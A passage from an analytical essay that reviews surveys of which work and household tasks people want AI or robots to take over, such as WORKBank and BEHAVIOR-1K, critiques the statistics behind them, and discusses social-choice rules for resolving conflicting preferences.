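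| Telling customers about travel changes or confirming reservations | Ticket agents | 1.67 |
| Writing stories and articles | Editors | 1.60 |
| Tracing lost baggage | Ticket agents | 1.50 |

Record-keeping dominates the top of the list. When workers rated a task 3 or higher, their most common reason, given in 69.38% of cases, was that automation would free up time for more valuable work. The bottom is more mixed and includes writing and graphic design, as one would expect, but also tracing lost baggage and examining accounts.

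In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks had an average rating above 3. Some people in these jobs still wanted AI for parts of their work. One art director wanted "no content creation" from AI but hoped it would make things less repetitive and tedious.

Tax preparers gave scheduling appointments the highest possible rating for automation, 5, but scheduling is a small part of their job. Dental receptionists might well rate it differently, because booking is a much larger part of theirs. Ticket agents, whose work is closer to a receptionist's, gave only 1.67 to contacting customers about their reservations. Developers should therefore check which occupation a rating comes from before concluding that workers in general want AI to book appointments.

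Workers were somewhat less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed or tasks whose automation might put them out of work. Shao and colleagues found that the desire for automation had a rank correlation of −0.28 with enjoyment and −0.22 with fear of job loss, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. Enjoyment mattered at least as much as fear, which is some evidence that workers don't defend their tasks only to protect their income. But both correlations are weak. Plenty of people would hand over a task they like, perhaps because they have another they like more.

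### Disagreement about the same task

People who do the same task often disagree about whether they want to keep it. Shao and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from differences between tasks, after allowing for workers' age, income, attitudes to AI and other characteristics. The variance between tasks was 0.066 and the remaining variance was 1.254, so the share due to tasks was:

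0.066 ÷ (0.066 + 1.254) = 0.05, or 5%

The other 95% came from disagreement between people rating the same task and from noise in their answers. With a variance of 0.066, a typical task differed from the average task by only about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Workers with more than ten years in their occupation gave ratings 0.23 points higher than those with one or two years, nearly as large a difference.

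Shao and colleagues also report a much higher share, 40.5%, for a subset of 238 tasks. But they picked tasks on which workers agreed and whose average ratings were far from the overall mean, and both criteria push the share up. The subset suggests that workers agree about some tasks, but it doesn't show that they agree about most.

This is a practical problem because each task received few ratings. The researchers collected 7,016 ratings before exclusions, or no more than about eight per task on average. Averaging eight ratings reduces the variance from individual workers to 1.254 ÷ 8, or about 0.157, which is still more than twice the variance between tasks. By that estimate, less than a third of the variation among task averages reflects real differences between tasks, and the rest comes from which workers happened to rate them.

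The 5.00 for scheduling and the 1.50 for tracing baggage would therefore probably move towards the middle if more people rated those tasks. Results that combine many tasks, such as the 17.1% for arts and media, are more reliable. This helped Li and colleagues when they built JobBench, because they first chose occupations by average desire, which draws on more answers than any single task's rating.

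Developers couldn't please everyone who does a task by relying on workers' average preferences, even if those averages were perfectly accurate. If one editor wants AI to write the headlines and another would hate it, no ranking of tasks can satisfy both, but software that each can switch off might.

### How much human involvement

A worker may want help with a task without wanting to give it up, so Shao and colleagues also had workers rate each task on the Human Agency Scale, their five-level scale of human involvement. At H1, AI does the task alone. At H2, it needs a little human input to do its best work. At H3, the human and AI are equal partners. At H4, AI needs human input to complete the task successfully, and at H5, it needs continuous human involvement.

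Workers in 47 of the 104 occupations chose equal partnership most often. Only editors mostly chose H5, meaning the task needs continuous human involvement. For 16 occupations, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents, the AI specialists who rated the same tasks mostly chose H1, meaning AI does the task alone. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the specialists did on 47.5% of tasks. Shao and colleagues report on their project page that the workers' level was two steps higher on 16.4% of tasks.

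The researchers interpret this as a preference for more human agency, and they expect friction as AI improves. But they had asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", which is a question about what the task requires, not what workers prefer. A lawyer who answers H4 may love drafting contracts, or she may think AI would get them wrong without her. Either group could be right, since the specialists know more about AI and the workers know more about the tasks. The 47.5% therefore reflects, at least partly, a disagreement about what the work requires, and it doesn't show that workers are attached to nearly half their tasks.

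### The 41% claim about startups

Shao and colleagues combined the workers' desire ratings with the specialists' ratings of AI's capability to divide the tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Workers' desire | AI's capability | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Green light | High | High | 43.13% |
| Red light | Low | High | 31.64% |
| Research and development opportunity | High | Low | 12.68% |
| Low priority | Low | Low | 12.56% |

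The two high-desire zones contain 55.8% of tasks, although only 46.1% averaged above 3. Perhaps the researchers counted an average of exactly 3 as high.

They then matched AI companies backed by Y Combinator to the tasks and found that 41.0% of the matches fell in the red light and low priority zones. They call this a critical mismatch between investment and workers' wishes. It sounds as if startups are working hard to automate work that people want to keep.

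But the same two zones contain 44.2% of all tasks (31.64% plus 12.56%). If startups had picked tasks at random, about 44.2% of the matches would have landed there. The actual share is slightly lower, so startups leaned a little towards the tasks that workers wanted to hand over. Shao and colleagues found no significant difference between the zones in the average number of companies per task.

Startups therefore look indifferent to workers' wishes, with no sign that they prefer to automate tasks workers want to keep. Someone who thinks workers should guide development can still reasonably object that startups don't strongly favor the green light and opportunity zones. Their choices lean towards software and business analysis instead.

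A more serious problem is that the matching doesn't separate products that automate a task from products that help workers do it. The researchers gave a language model a description of each of 1,723 AI companies and asked whether workers who do a task were "a primary or explicitly intended user group" of the product. They told the model to answer no when in doubt. A company that sells sketching software to graphic designers would count as a match for sketching, even if designers used it to do more of the work they enjoy.

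A company that sells a phone agent to dentists, on the other hand, might not match any of the receptionist's tasks, because the dentist is the customer and the receptionist may never use the product. The method is thus better at finding tools for workers than at finding products that replace workers, although people worry most about the products that replace them. Neither the 41.0% nor the comparison with 44.2% measures how many startups are trying to replace workers who would rather keep their tasks.

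The figure also counts matches and not money, so a two-person startup can count for as much as a company with thousands of customers.

The researchers also matched academic papers to tasks, this time by whether the research applied to the task. They found it encouraging that more papers fell in the opportunity zone. But 96% of the 1,222 papers they matched applied to the same task, applying theoretical expertise to new technology. That task is so broad that the matches are very weak evidence of where academics are directing their effort.

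### Why low priority tasks can become red light tasks

The zones describe AI as it was in early 2025. A task is "low priority" if workers don't much want AI to do it and AI can't do it well. If AI gets better at the task and workers don't change their minds, the task moves into the red light zone.

Suppose editors rate their desire for AI to plan a magazine issue at 2, and specialists rate AI's ability to do it at 2, which makes the task low priority. If the specialists raise their rating to 4 two years later and the editors' rating stays at 2, the task gets a red light. This can happen without any developer targeting magazine planning, because a model that improves at writing and reasoning in general may also improve at planning.

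If AI became capable of all 844 tasks and workers' ratings stayed the same, the red light zone would grow from 31.64% of tasks to 44.2%, and the green light zone from 43.13% to 55.8%. The name "low priority" is therefore misleading from a worker's point of view, because it implies that these tasks can wait, when the best time to decide whether AI should do them may be before it can.

Workers' ratings could also change. In the interviews, 28.0% of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI. Within that group, 45.0% distrusted its accuracy, ability or reliability, and 23.0% feared it would replace them. Those who distrusted AI may become more open to it as it improves.

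*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents in everyday life and work, provides some support for this. Each one-point increase in people's trust in AI went with a preference for automation about 0.47 points higher, on a five-point scale. The survey doesn't show that trust causes the preference, since enthusiasm for AI could produce both. But if trust does cause it, some low priority tasks will become green light tasks as AI improves. The tasks most likely to end up with a red light are the ones people want to keep for reasons unrelated to AI's mistakes.

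### Whether AI is reaching the enjoyable tasks

Ranjit and colleagues compared tasks that AI is likely to affect with tasks that it isn't, to see which ones workers themselves find meaningful. They recruited 202 US workers on Prolific, who rated 171 tasks that they knew very well. The workers responded to 33 statements and questions about each task, such as whether it felt pointless, gave them freedom or helped them build relationships.

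The language model GPT-4o then rated tasks in the role of a worker in each occupation, which extended the ratings to 10,131 tasks. Ranjit and colleagues based their main results on these ratings.

The more exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, while the less exposed tasks scored higher on emotional awareness, in-person contact, building relationships and social connection. Ranjit and colleagues conclude that the central risk of AI may be "mass demoralization" rather than mass unemployment, because workers could keep their jobs but lose the best parts of them.

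The differences are small for such a strong conclusion. Ranjit and colleagues counted a difference as a finding if it was statistically significant and larger than 0.1 points on a five-point scale. An average gap of 0.1 would result if one worker in ten rated the exposed tasks a point higher and the other nine saw no difference. The researchers say the gaps are often considerably larger within particular sectors, so the average may understate the problem for some workers.

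The result for creativity is also less secure than the others. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only ratings from people, six of the seven differences held up, including those for happiness and freedom, but the difference for creativity did not. The claim that AI is reaching creative tasks in particular therefore depends on GPT-4o's guesses about what workers would say. The human sample may have been too small to detect the difference, especially since the researchers favored exposed tasks when choosing it.

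The researchers checked whether GPT-4o was a good stand-in. Adding its ratings to the workers' ratings raised a standard measure of agreement by 0.108, from 0.634 to 0.742. When they shuffled the model's ratings across tasks, agreement still rose by 0.079. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement therefore didn't depend on matching the model's ratings to the right tasks. The rest did, which is some reassurance, but not much when the differences at issue can be as small as 0.1 points.

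Eloundou and colleagues had defined exposure by whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. Ranjit and colleagues instead called a task exposed if it was in the top quarter of an index that links AI patents to O\*NET tasks. Patents show what inventors have tried to protect, but a company may never turn a patented idea into a product, and even if it does, the product may help people with the task instead of taking it over.

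In WORKBank, by contrast, specialists' ratings of what AI could do had a correlation of 0.17 with workers' desire for automation. Workers were, if anything, slightly more willing to have AI take over the tasks it could do better. The two results can both be true, since each is weak and they measure different things. Neither suggests a strong relationship between what AI can do and what workers want to keep.

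Ranjit and colleagues also surveyed 197 "developers", but few of them are likely to decide which tasks laboratories and startups choose to automate. They were Prolific participants who used AI at least weekly and worked mainly in software, data, IT or machine learning. Some may well build AI systems, but the screening questions didn't require it.

Developers also answered questions about how an AI system should behave. They disagreed with workers most over whether it should be polite or straightforward, with an average gap of 1.6 points in the 16 sectors where the difference was significant. This mismatch could make AI annoying to work with, but it doesn't show that anyone is automating the wrong tasks.

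### Tasks that feel pointless

In June 2026, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues published a follow-up on the tasks people are glad to lose, *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* They analyzed 620 ratings by the same 202 workers of the same 171 tasks. They took their idea from David Graeber's argument that many people have jobs they privately consider pointless.

The researchers applied this to individual tasks, using five statements. For example, workers said whether anything important would change if they stopped doing the task, and whether they did it only "to satisfy bureaucracy or appearances". The answers were correlated strongly enough to form a single score.

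An increase of one standard deviation in that score was associated with a 0.39-point higher desire for automation on the five-point scale. Workers also thought AI would need less human involvement in tasks they considered pointless. The model adjusted for task and occupation, so the 0.39 points mainly reflects differences between people who do the same task. Someone who thinks a form is useless wants AI to fill it in, while a colleague who sees the point of it may prefer to do it herself. This may explain some of the disagreement within tasks in WORKBank, though a worker who is fed up with her job might also call every task pointless and want them all automated.

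It is hard to predict from a job description which tasks these will be. In the same study, a nurse rated ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful but saw less meaning in recording patients' vital signs. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) similarly notes that a physically demanding activity can be meaningful to the person who does it. A developer who automates whatever looks unpleasant from outside will sometimes take away work that people value.

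A task can also feel pointless and still be useful. Processing loan applications scored high for pointlessness, but it is useful to an applicant waiting to buy a house. Ghia and colleagues accept this and recommend automating such tasks rather than dropping them, as long as AI can do them reliably. This ought to be the easiest case to agree on, because the worker wants to be rid of the task, the applicant wants a quick and correct answer, and the bank wants to save money.

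Yet these tasks don't seem especially exposed to AI. Ranjit and colleagues found seven differences between more and less exposed tasks, and none involved the five statements about pointlessness. The comparison may have missed something, because GPT-4o's judgments of pointlessness varied less than people's did. As it stands, though, it doesn't support the hope that AI will naturally take over the pointless work first.

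### What workers use AI for

The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude use, although workers who could choose freely would probably use AI most for the tasks they want to hand over. The number of people in those occupations is one reason to distrust this figure, and *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) gives another.

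The software that sorts conversations into O\*NET tasks usually has no information about the user's job. If a tax preparer asks Claude to tidy up a letter to a client, the software may classify that as editing and count it as editors' work. In ChatGPT data, more than 15% of conversations were classified as editing written materials or documents, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. Figures such as the 1.26% could therefore be far too low for occupations whose paperwork resembles that of other occupations.

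Bick and colleagues surveyed nearly 14,000 US workers in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important tasks in their occupation, ticked the ones they did, and said which of those AI regularly helped with. By May 2026, 45% of workers used AI in their jobs. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used it. But AI use was much less common for individual tasks, and only 2.8% of tasks were done with AI by a majority of the workers who do them.

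Workers used AI most for reading documents to gather technical information (61.3%) and preparing research reports (60.7%). Clerical workers used it far less than exposure scores would predict. Bick and colleagues calculated the predicted rates in the table from Eloundou and colleagues' published scores.

| Occupation | Workers who use AI | Predicted from exposure |
|---|---:|---:|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |
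| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 16.8% | 61.0% |
| Data entry keyers | 26.7% | 56.1% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% | 52.4% |

In WORKBank, data entry keyers gave 4.33 to storing completed documents and 4.25 to keeping logs of their work, two of the twenty highest ratings. Only ten of them took part, so the exact numbers mean little. But they seem to want help with their paperwork, and people in their occupation use AI at about half the predicted rate. This supports the idea behind the 1.26% figure, even if the figure is unreliable.

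Bick and colleagues suggest several reasons. Clerical workers may have less technical skill or less to gain from working faster. Their employers may also have fixed procedures or rules about confidential data. A medical secretary who would like AI to handle her patient records can't simply paste them into a chatbot. Chief executives have more freedom to decide how they work, and they use AI much more than predicted. How much people use AI therefore depends on what they are allowed to do as well as what they want.

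Whether workers use AI for a task also depends heavily on the individual. The task itself explained only about 11% of the variation in AI use. Accounting for which person was doing it raised that to 44%, while education, race, sex and age added very little. Bick and colleagues think part of the reason is experience, since people who learn to use AI for one task tend to start using it for others. If they are right, low use today may partly mean that many workers haven't yet had a reason to learn, and their wishes could predict future use better than their current habits do.

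AI may be doing more front-desk work than the receptionists' 7.6% suggests. If a dentist installs software that answers the phone, the receptionist gets fewer calls but isn't using AI herself. Bick and colleagues counted the AI that workers use themselves, and the matching of startups to tasks looked for products aimed at workers. Both methods can miss AI that an employer buys to do a task without the person who used to do it.

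### The mismatch that the evidence supports

Maciejewska feared that AI would take the art and leave her the chores. WORKBank suggests that workers in arts and media are less eager than most to hand over their tasks, but it doesn't show that startups seek those tasks out. The low-desire zones contained 41.0% of startups' matches, compared with the 44.2% expected if startups had ignored workers' wishes completely. There is evidence that exposed tasks are more enjoyable than others, but the differences may be as small as a tenth of a point.

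The evidence better supports the complaint that developers neglect work that workers want automated. Workers would like AI to take over a good deal of record-keeping and other paperwork, but neither the distribution of startups nor the use of AI at work shows much effort to automate it. The shortfall in AI use is large among clerical workers, at 29 percentage points for data entry keyers and 44 for medical secretaries. Developers are only partly responsible for this shortfall, because employers' rules and workers' experience with AI also affect use.

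The mismatch could be bigger among the products that these studies are likely to miss. To find out, researchers would have to count the products employers buy to automate tasks, then ask the workers who did those tasks whether they had wanted to keep them.

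## What happens when people want different tasks automated

Counting products and interviewing workers would show developers which wishes they are neglecting, but not what to do when those wishes conflict. Workers who do the same task often disagree about whether it should be automated, and consulting customers and the public adds more disagreement. Developers then need a rule for deciding between conflicting preferences, and the choice of rule can change the decision.

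Housework is a good place to start, because surveys about chores show how much wishes differ even without an employer involved.

### Mopping floors and opening presents

*BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities for robots in simulated houses, gardens, offices and other places. To choose the activities, the researchers surveyed 1,461 people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. Participants saw 50 activities at a time and were asked to "rate how much you want a robot to do this activity for you", from 1 to 10. Each activity got 50 ratings.

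The top eight of the 2,090 tasks were all cleaning tasks. Washing the floor came first, and cleaning up after a wild party came third. The bottom eight included playing squash, throwing darts, buying a ring and mixing baby cereal, and opening presents came last. Most of these are things people do for their own sake, so having a robot do them would defeat the purpose. Mixing baby cereal is harder to explain, but perhaps people like feeding a baby or don't trust a robot to do it.

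Researchers chose the 100 activities in Stanford's earlier benchmark themselves. The *BEHAVIOR-100 Activity Gallery* lists opening presents among them, a task people may rather not hand to a robot. For the new benchmark, Li and colleagues surveyed 1,461 people about what they wanted a robot to do, then took the 909 activities with the highest ratings and added 91 from the old benchmark.

Technical convenience narrowed the public's choices before the survey, as it did with the benchmarks for office work. The researchers removed activities that their simulation couldn't handle, such as steaming clothes, reading a book, and anything involving other people or live animals. Respondents therefore couldn't say, for example, whether they wanted a robot to help their grandmother out of the bath.

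The researchers checked whether the word "robot" was putting people off. In a pilot, they found no significant difference when they asked about an "assistant" or "automation" instead. They also rejected participants whose ratings barely varied. This removes people who click without reading, but would also remove someone who sincerely wanted a robot to do nothing.

A benchmark with 1,000 tasks can include the ones that many different people most want automated, so Li and colleagues never had to decide whether to favor people who hate mopping or people who hate ironing. A startup that can afford to develop only one robot has to make that choice.

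### Unpleasant chores and long chores

Stanford describes the benchmark's activities as ones "that people actually spend time on and want help with". But Ray, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Automate This?* that the tasks people most want help with are not the ones that take the most time.

Ray and colleagues compared the robot survey with the 2021 American Time Use Survey, in which the US government records how people spend their days. Some of its respondents rated how they had felt during three activities the day before, on scales from 0 to 6. The researchers sorted the robot survey's activities into the government's categories, counting changing the sheets as interior cleaning, for example, and left out paid work. Then they ranked the categories by each measure and compared the rankings.

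The desire for a robot had almost no correlation with time spent (rank correlation 0.03). Its correlation was −0.36 with happiness and 0.30 with pain, so people tended to want robots for activities that involved less happiness or more pain. The correlations with stress (0.22) and meaningfulness (−0.21) went in the expected directions but could easily be due to chance. Sadness and tiredness had little correlation with the desire for a robot.

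The table shows how some of the 20 household activities ranked, with 1 as the highest.

| Activity | Desire for a robot | Time spent | Happiness | Pain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exterior cleaning | 1 | 10 | 17 | 1 |
| Kitchen and food clean-up | 2 | 5 | 18 | 7 |
| Interior cleaning | 3 | 2 | 16 | 3 |
| Laundry | 7 | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Home security | 15 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| Preparing food and drink | 20 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

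Maciejewska's choice of dishes and laundry looks fairly typical. Cooking takes more time than any other activity on the list, and it is the one people least want a robot to do. A developer who valued household tasks by the hours they take, much as GDPval values office tasks, would start with cooking. Ray and colleagues suggest that roboticists work on cleaning up after cooking instead.

However, the link with happiness is only moderate. A correlation of −0.36 means the happiness ranking accounts for about 13% of the variation in the desire ranking (0.36 squared). Home security, for example, came last for happiness but only fifteenth for desire. The result for pain is less certain because it barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance in a study that ran dozens of such tests.

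The surveys also covered different people, so the results show that people want robots for the kinds of activity people tend to dislike, but not that the individuals who dislike an activity are the ones who want a robot to do it. Someone who hates cleaning might be happy to pay a cleaner and not want a robot. In WORKBank, where the same workers rated both enjoyment and automation, the link was also weak but in the same direction.

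### Whose laundry it is

Ray and colleagues report that American women spend about twice as much time as men on housework such as laundry and sweeping, while men more often do yard work. Men ranked laundry and sewing much higher for automation than women did, while women ranked repairs, lawn care, and heating and cooling higher than men did. Each gender tended to want robots more than the other did for the tasks it spent less time on, with a correlation of −0.42 between the differences in desire and the differences in time.

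The pattern is less certain for women than for men. When the researchers compared each group with everyone, the correlation was −0.43 for men but only −0.18 for women, which could be due to chance.

The researchers suggest that people want someone or something to do these chores for them. People may also avoid the chores they dislike most, or assume that nobody could enjoy a chore they rarely do themselves. Which explanation is right matters for deciding whose ratings to use. If a man wants a laundry robot because he hates doing laundry, his wish should count like anyone else's. If he is guessing that his wife hates it, it would be better to ask her.

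An average rating gives equal weight to someone who does the laundry every day and someone who never does it. About 55% of participants in the robot survey were men, who tend to do less laundry, so the laundry rating leans slightly towards their views. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem for work tasks by having people rate only tasks they had done, but this meant they learned nothing about what everyone else wanted.

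Men and women also seemed to have different reasons. Stress was the best predictor of what women wanted automated (0.32), and low happiness was the best predictor for men (−0.36). The happiness correlation wasn't much weaker for women (−0.27), so that part of the difference may be noise.

The survey is even less informative about the rich, because Ray and colleagues could identify only 35 participants with high incomes. They report that, compared with participants overall, this group seemed to want robots for activities that made them happier, which would be surprising if it held up in a larger sample. High earners will probably be among the first people able to afford a capable household robot, so developers who build what buyers want may end up serving people whose wishes hardly affected the benchmark.

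### Travel, work and therapy

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* covers tasks for AI agents both inside and outside work. Between April and July 2026, 289 US adults who had used AI each considered nine of 45 tasks, one chosen at random from the five in each area of life. They said how much of each task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it, from none (0) to the entire amount (4), and what they would pay for it as a one-time service.

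| Area of life | Average desire (0–4) | Median one-time payment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Travel | 2.40 | $5.00 |
| Communication | 2.37 | $6.50 |
| Learning | 2.26 | $10.00 |
| Household | 2.09 | $10.00 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | $10.00 |
| Workplace | 1.96 | $15.00 |
| Physical health | 1.95 | $10.00 |
| Creative work | 1.93 | $10.00 |
| Mental health | 1.51 | $5.00 |

A developer could rank a different area first depending on how they compare these answers. Travel has the highest average. Communication has the largest share of people who want AI to do the entire task, at 25.3%. Learning has the smallest share who want AI to do none of it, at 9.7%, and the workplace has the highest median payment.

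Some of these leads are too small to mean much. Travel is ahead of communication by 0.03 points, and the 9.7% who wanted no AI for learning are about 28 people, compared with 30 for travel. The rankings for desire and payment differ more substantially. Travel came first for desire but tied for last on payment, while the workplace came sixth for desire and first on payment.

The survey gives a partial explanation. People who wanted more automation were more likely to pay something for it, but among those who would pay, expecting to save money predicted a higher amount and wanting more automation didn't. Someone may be delighted to have AI write her packing list but think it is worth only $5, while she might pay more for help with job applications because it could lead to a better salary.

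The ranking also depends on which tasks the researchers put in each area. Household tasks ranked only fourth, but the five tasks in that area included finding recipes and choosing films. None involved cleaning, which people in the robot survey were eager to hand over.

An average can also hide disagreement. In personal finance, 18.7% wanted AI to do nothing and 17.0% wanted it to do everything. A product that did about half the work would be fairly close to the average of 2.07 but could disappoint both groups.

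The participants were unusually comfortable with AI, with 62% feeling positive about it and more than half using chatbots at least daily. Even so, some worried that their lives would become "less exciting or fulfilling" if AI could fully do the task, a worry the survey measured on a five-point scale. Each extra point of worry went with 0.077 points less desire for automation, after adjusting for trust, expected savings and other factors. The difference between "not at all worried" and "extremely worried" was therefore about 0.3 points, which is real but small, about the size of the gap between travel and household tasks. The association with trust in AI was six times as strong.

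The 0.3-point figure is an average over nine areas, so it doesn't show that fulfillment matters little to people. Worry about fulfillment probably works differently for canceling subscriptions than for writing a journal. The study had fewer than 60 answers per task on average, too few to test this reliably for each task.

Customers and workers can also disagree about whether to automate a task. One of the travel tasks was following up on a lost bag, which ticket agents in WORKBank were especially unwilling to hand over. A traveler might want AI to keep contacting the airline all night, while the agent would rather deal with people.

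### Five people and three tasks

An invented example shows how much the rule can matter even when everyone answers honestly and there is no sampling error. Ann, Bob, Cat, Dan and Eve rate how much they want AI to do tasks X, Y and Z, from 1 to 5. A developer can afford to automate only one of the tasks. The amounts in brackets are the most each person would pay.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
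| Ann | 5 ($10) | 4 ($8) | 1 ($0) |
| Bob | 5 ($10) | 4 ($8) | 1 ($0) |
| Cat | 5 ($10) | 4 ($8) | 1 ($0) |
| Dan | 1 ($0) | 5 ($8) | 4 ($8) |
| Eve | 1 ($0) | 4 ($8) | 5 ($100) |
| **First choices** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average rating** | 3.4 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| **Total payment** | $30 | $40 | $108 |

If the developer counts first choices, X wins with three out of five. If it averages the ratings, Y wins. If it adds up what people would pay, Z wins by a wide margin. Suppose Dan and Eve are the ones who do X, and they enjoy it. If the people who do a task can veto its automation, their veto rules out X, and the developer still needs another rule to choose between Y and Z.

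All these rules use the same five people's wishes, but they give different results because they are based on different assumptions about how to compare one person's wishes with another's.

Counting first choices gives everyone one vote, which avoids comparing how strongly people feel. But it also ignores useful information about how people rate the options below their first choice. That is why X wins, even though Ann, Bob and Cat would each lose one rating point in a switch to Y, while Dan would gain four and Eve three.

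Averaging uses that information, but it assumes that a point means the same thing to everyone. That seems unlikely in the robot survey, where some participants gave an average of 1.9 out of 10 and others 9.3. The second group may have wanted robots far more, or they may just have been more willing to give high numbers. Their lists of activities also differed. A researcher could adjust everyone's ratings to the same average and spread, but that would assume that everyone wants automation equally overall, which is also a comparison between people.

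Averaging ratings also lets people gain by exaggerating. If Ann, Bob and Cat know that the developer will build the winner, they can make X win by rating Y at 1 instead of 4, which lowers Y's average to 2.4. People have little reason to do this in an academic survey, but they would have more if a laboratory promised to follow the results.

### Using only people's rankings

A possible compromise uses each person's whole ranking but not the strength of their preferences. *Voting Methods*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a method of this kind proposed by the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. With three tasks, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. X gets six points from Ann, Bob and Cat. Y also gets six, with three from the same people, two from Dan and one from Eve. Z gets three.

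So X and Y tie. Without Z on the list, X would have beaten Y by three votes to two. Whether X or Y is the better choice shouldn't depend on whether Z is also on the list, especially if the developer isn't going to build Z. This matters for real surveys because researchers decide which tasks to include.

Other ranking methods run into trouble as well. The economist Kenneth Arrow, one of the founders of modern social choice theory, proved that no method based only on rankings can always produce a consistent overall ranking of three or more options while also meeting these conditions:

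- if everyone prefers one option to another, the overall ranking does too;
- the overall order of two options depends only on how people rank those two;
- no single person's preferences always decide the result.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising solution is to allow comparisons of how well off different people are. This is reasonable, since people make such comparisons all the time. A parent with one movie ticket, for example, has to judge which child would enjoy the film more. But the comparison is harder for a developer, who doesn't know the people involved as a parent does and sees only that two strangers both ticked 5 on a survey.

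### What a dollar measures

Total payment measures preferences in dollars, so Eve's 5 for Z can outweigh Ann's 5 for X, just as the banker's wishes outweighed the cleaner's. The developer's decision can therefore depend on how much money one person has. If Eve would pay $30 instead of $100, Z would bring in $38, and Y would win with $40.

The result would be the same if everyone had to pay the same price. The developer could charge $100 for Z and sell it only to Eve, which would still earn more than selling Y to all five people for $8 each.

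*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* includes an extreme version of Eve. The median one-time payment was $10, but one person offered $200,000, which adds about $82 to the average across all 2,429 usable answers. The paper sensibly reports medians. A median keeps a single huge offer from deciding the result, but it does so even if the offer was sincere, which a seller in a real market would find out by asking for the money.

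A veto assumes instead that some losses shouldn't be weighed against other people's gains at all. Dan and Eve can block X whether Ann, Bob and Cat would each pay $10 or $10,000. This protects Dan and Eve well, but the others can't show how badly they need X unless Dan and Eve are willing to accept payment for their agreement. If Ann is the only person who does Y, and she depends on it for her income but doesn't enjoy it, the veto protects her only if it covers income as well as enjoyment.

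None of these rules is best in every case. If the tasks are all minor chores and people have similar incomes, what people pay is a decent guide, because they have to back their stated preferences with money. Average ratings seem fairer when incomes differ a lot and nobody has much reason to exaggerate. A veto makes most sense where the people who do a task could lose something that money can't easily replace. A developer who publishes a ranking of "what people want automated" has already chosen a rule, and it would help to say which one.

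### When people can choose for themselves

Sometimes there is no need to combine people's preferences. If X is cooking dinner at home, Ann, Bob and Cat can let a robot cook while Dan and Eve cook for themselves. Dan and Eve don't need a veto, because the others' robots don't stop them from cooking.

Now suppose X is cooking in the restaurant where Ann, Bob and Cat eat. If those three switch to a cheaper restaurant with a robot chef, Dan and Eve may lose their cooking jobs. The ratings haven't changed and everyone is still free to choose, but Dan and Eve can no longer keep cooking there just by choosing to. Individual choice settles disagreements much better when people do the task for themselves than when they do it for others.

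It also works only if the developer builds enough of the options. Suppose each product costs $35 to develop and nothing to copy. Y and Z would cover their costs, but X would bring in only $30, so nobody builds it. Ann, Bob and Cat can still choose between Y and Z, but they can't get X, which they want most. If development costs fell to $25, all three products would be worth building and the conflict would disappear. Cheaper development therefore helps people with unusual wishes or small budgets.

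An optional setting can also help, as it might with the editors who disagree about headlines. In the survey of everyday tasks, one person wanted AI to find a suitable time for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Others wanted AI to act without asking. A couple can divide a task similarly, with the partner who loves cooking making dinner and a robot doing the dishes.

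People have less freedom to choose at work. If one editor writes headlines by hand and another uses AI to write them faster, their manager may start expecting everyone to work at the second editor's speed. The first editor can still refuse to use AI, but she may have to work evenings to keep up. An employer who says AI is optional should also say what happens to people who don't use it.

Some people also care about what others choose. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen assumes that certain matters, such as the color of your own walls, should be up to you even if most people would prefer another color. He proves that this freedom can conflict with the principle that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should too.

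In an invented example, a robot can cook for Ann, for Dan or for nobody. Dan thinks robot cooking is bad for people, so he would most like nobody to have it. If somebody must, he would rather put up with it himself than see Ann get used to it. Ann thinks Dan works too hard, so she would most like him to have the robot. Her second choice is to have it herself, and her last is for nobody to have it. If each decides about their own dinner, Dan refuses the robot and Ann accepts it, even though both would have preferred it to cook for Dan.

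Dan should probably mind his own business about dinner. It is less clear that a parent should do the same when she wants other people's children to learn to write without AI, so that her own child has someone to write to. The robot survey largely avoided such wishes about what others do because its questions were about what people wanted a robot to do for them, whereas a question about whether AI should ever lead a congregation encourages people to express them.

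Even in purely personal matters, choosing for oneself works best when the choice is easy to reverse. If Ann misses cooking, she can switch off the robot and make dinner tomorrow, but a cook who gives up her restaurant may not be able to get it back.

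## Whether people know which tasks they would miss

Ann can let the robot cook for a month and see whether she misses cooking. But when workers surveyed for WORKBank rated how much they wanted a task automated, few can have known what their job would be like without it. Their ratings were partly forecasts, and people may be bad at forecasting how they will feel.

If everybody overestimated by one point how relieved they would be to lose each task, a developer who ranked tasks by desire would still get them in the right order. Surveys mislead developers mainly if people are more mistaken about some tasks than about others. For example, people might notice the tedium of a task every day but not the skill it keeps up.

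### Flow and the paradox of work

In the early 1970s, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi interviewed surgeons, rock climbers, composers, dancers, chess players and athletes about the most challenging parts of their activities. *Applications of Flow to Work* (Moneta, 2017) lists what their descriptions had in common. People concentrated completely, felt at one with what they were doing and forgot about themselves. They also felt in control, knew how well they were doing and found the activity rewarding in itself. Csikszentmihalyi called this state flow.

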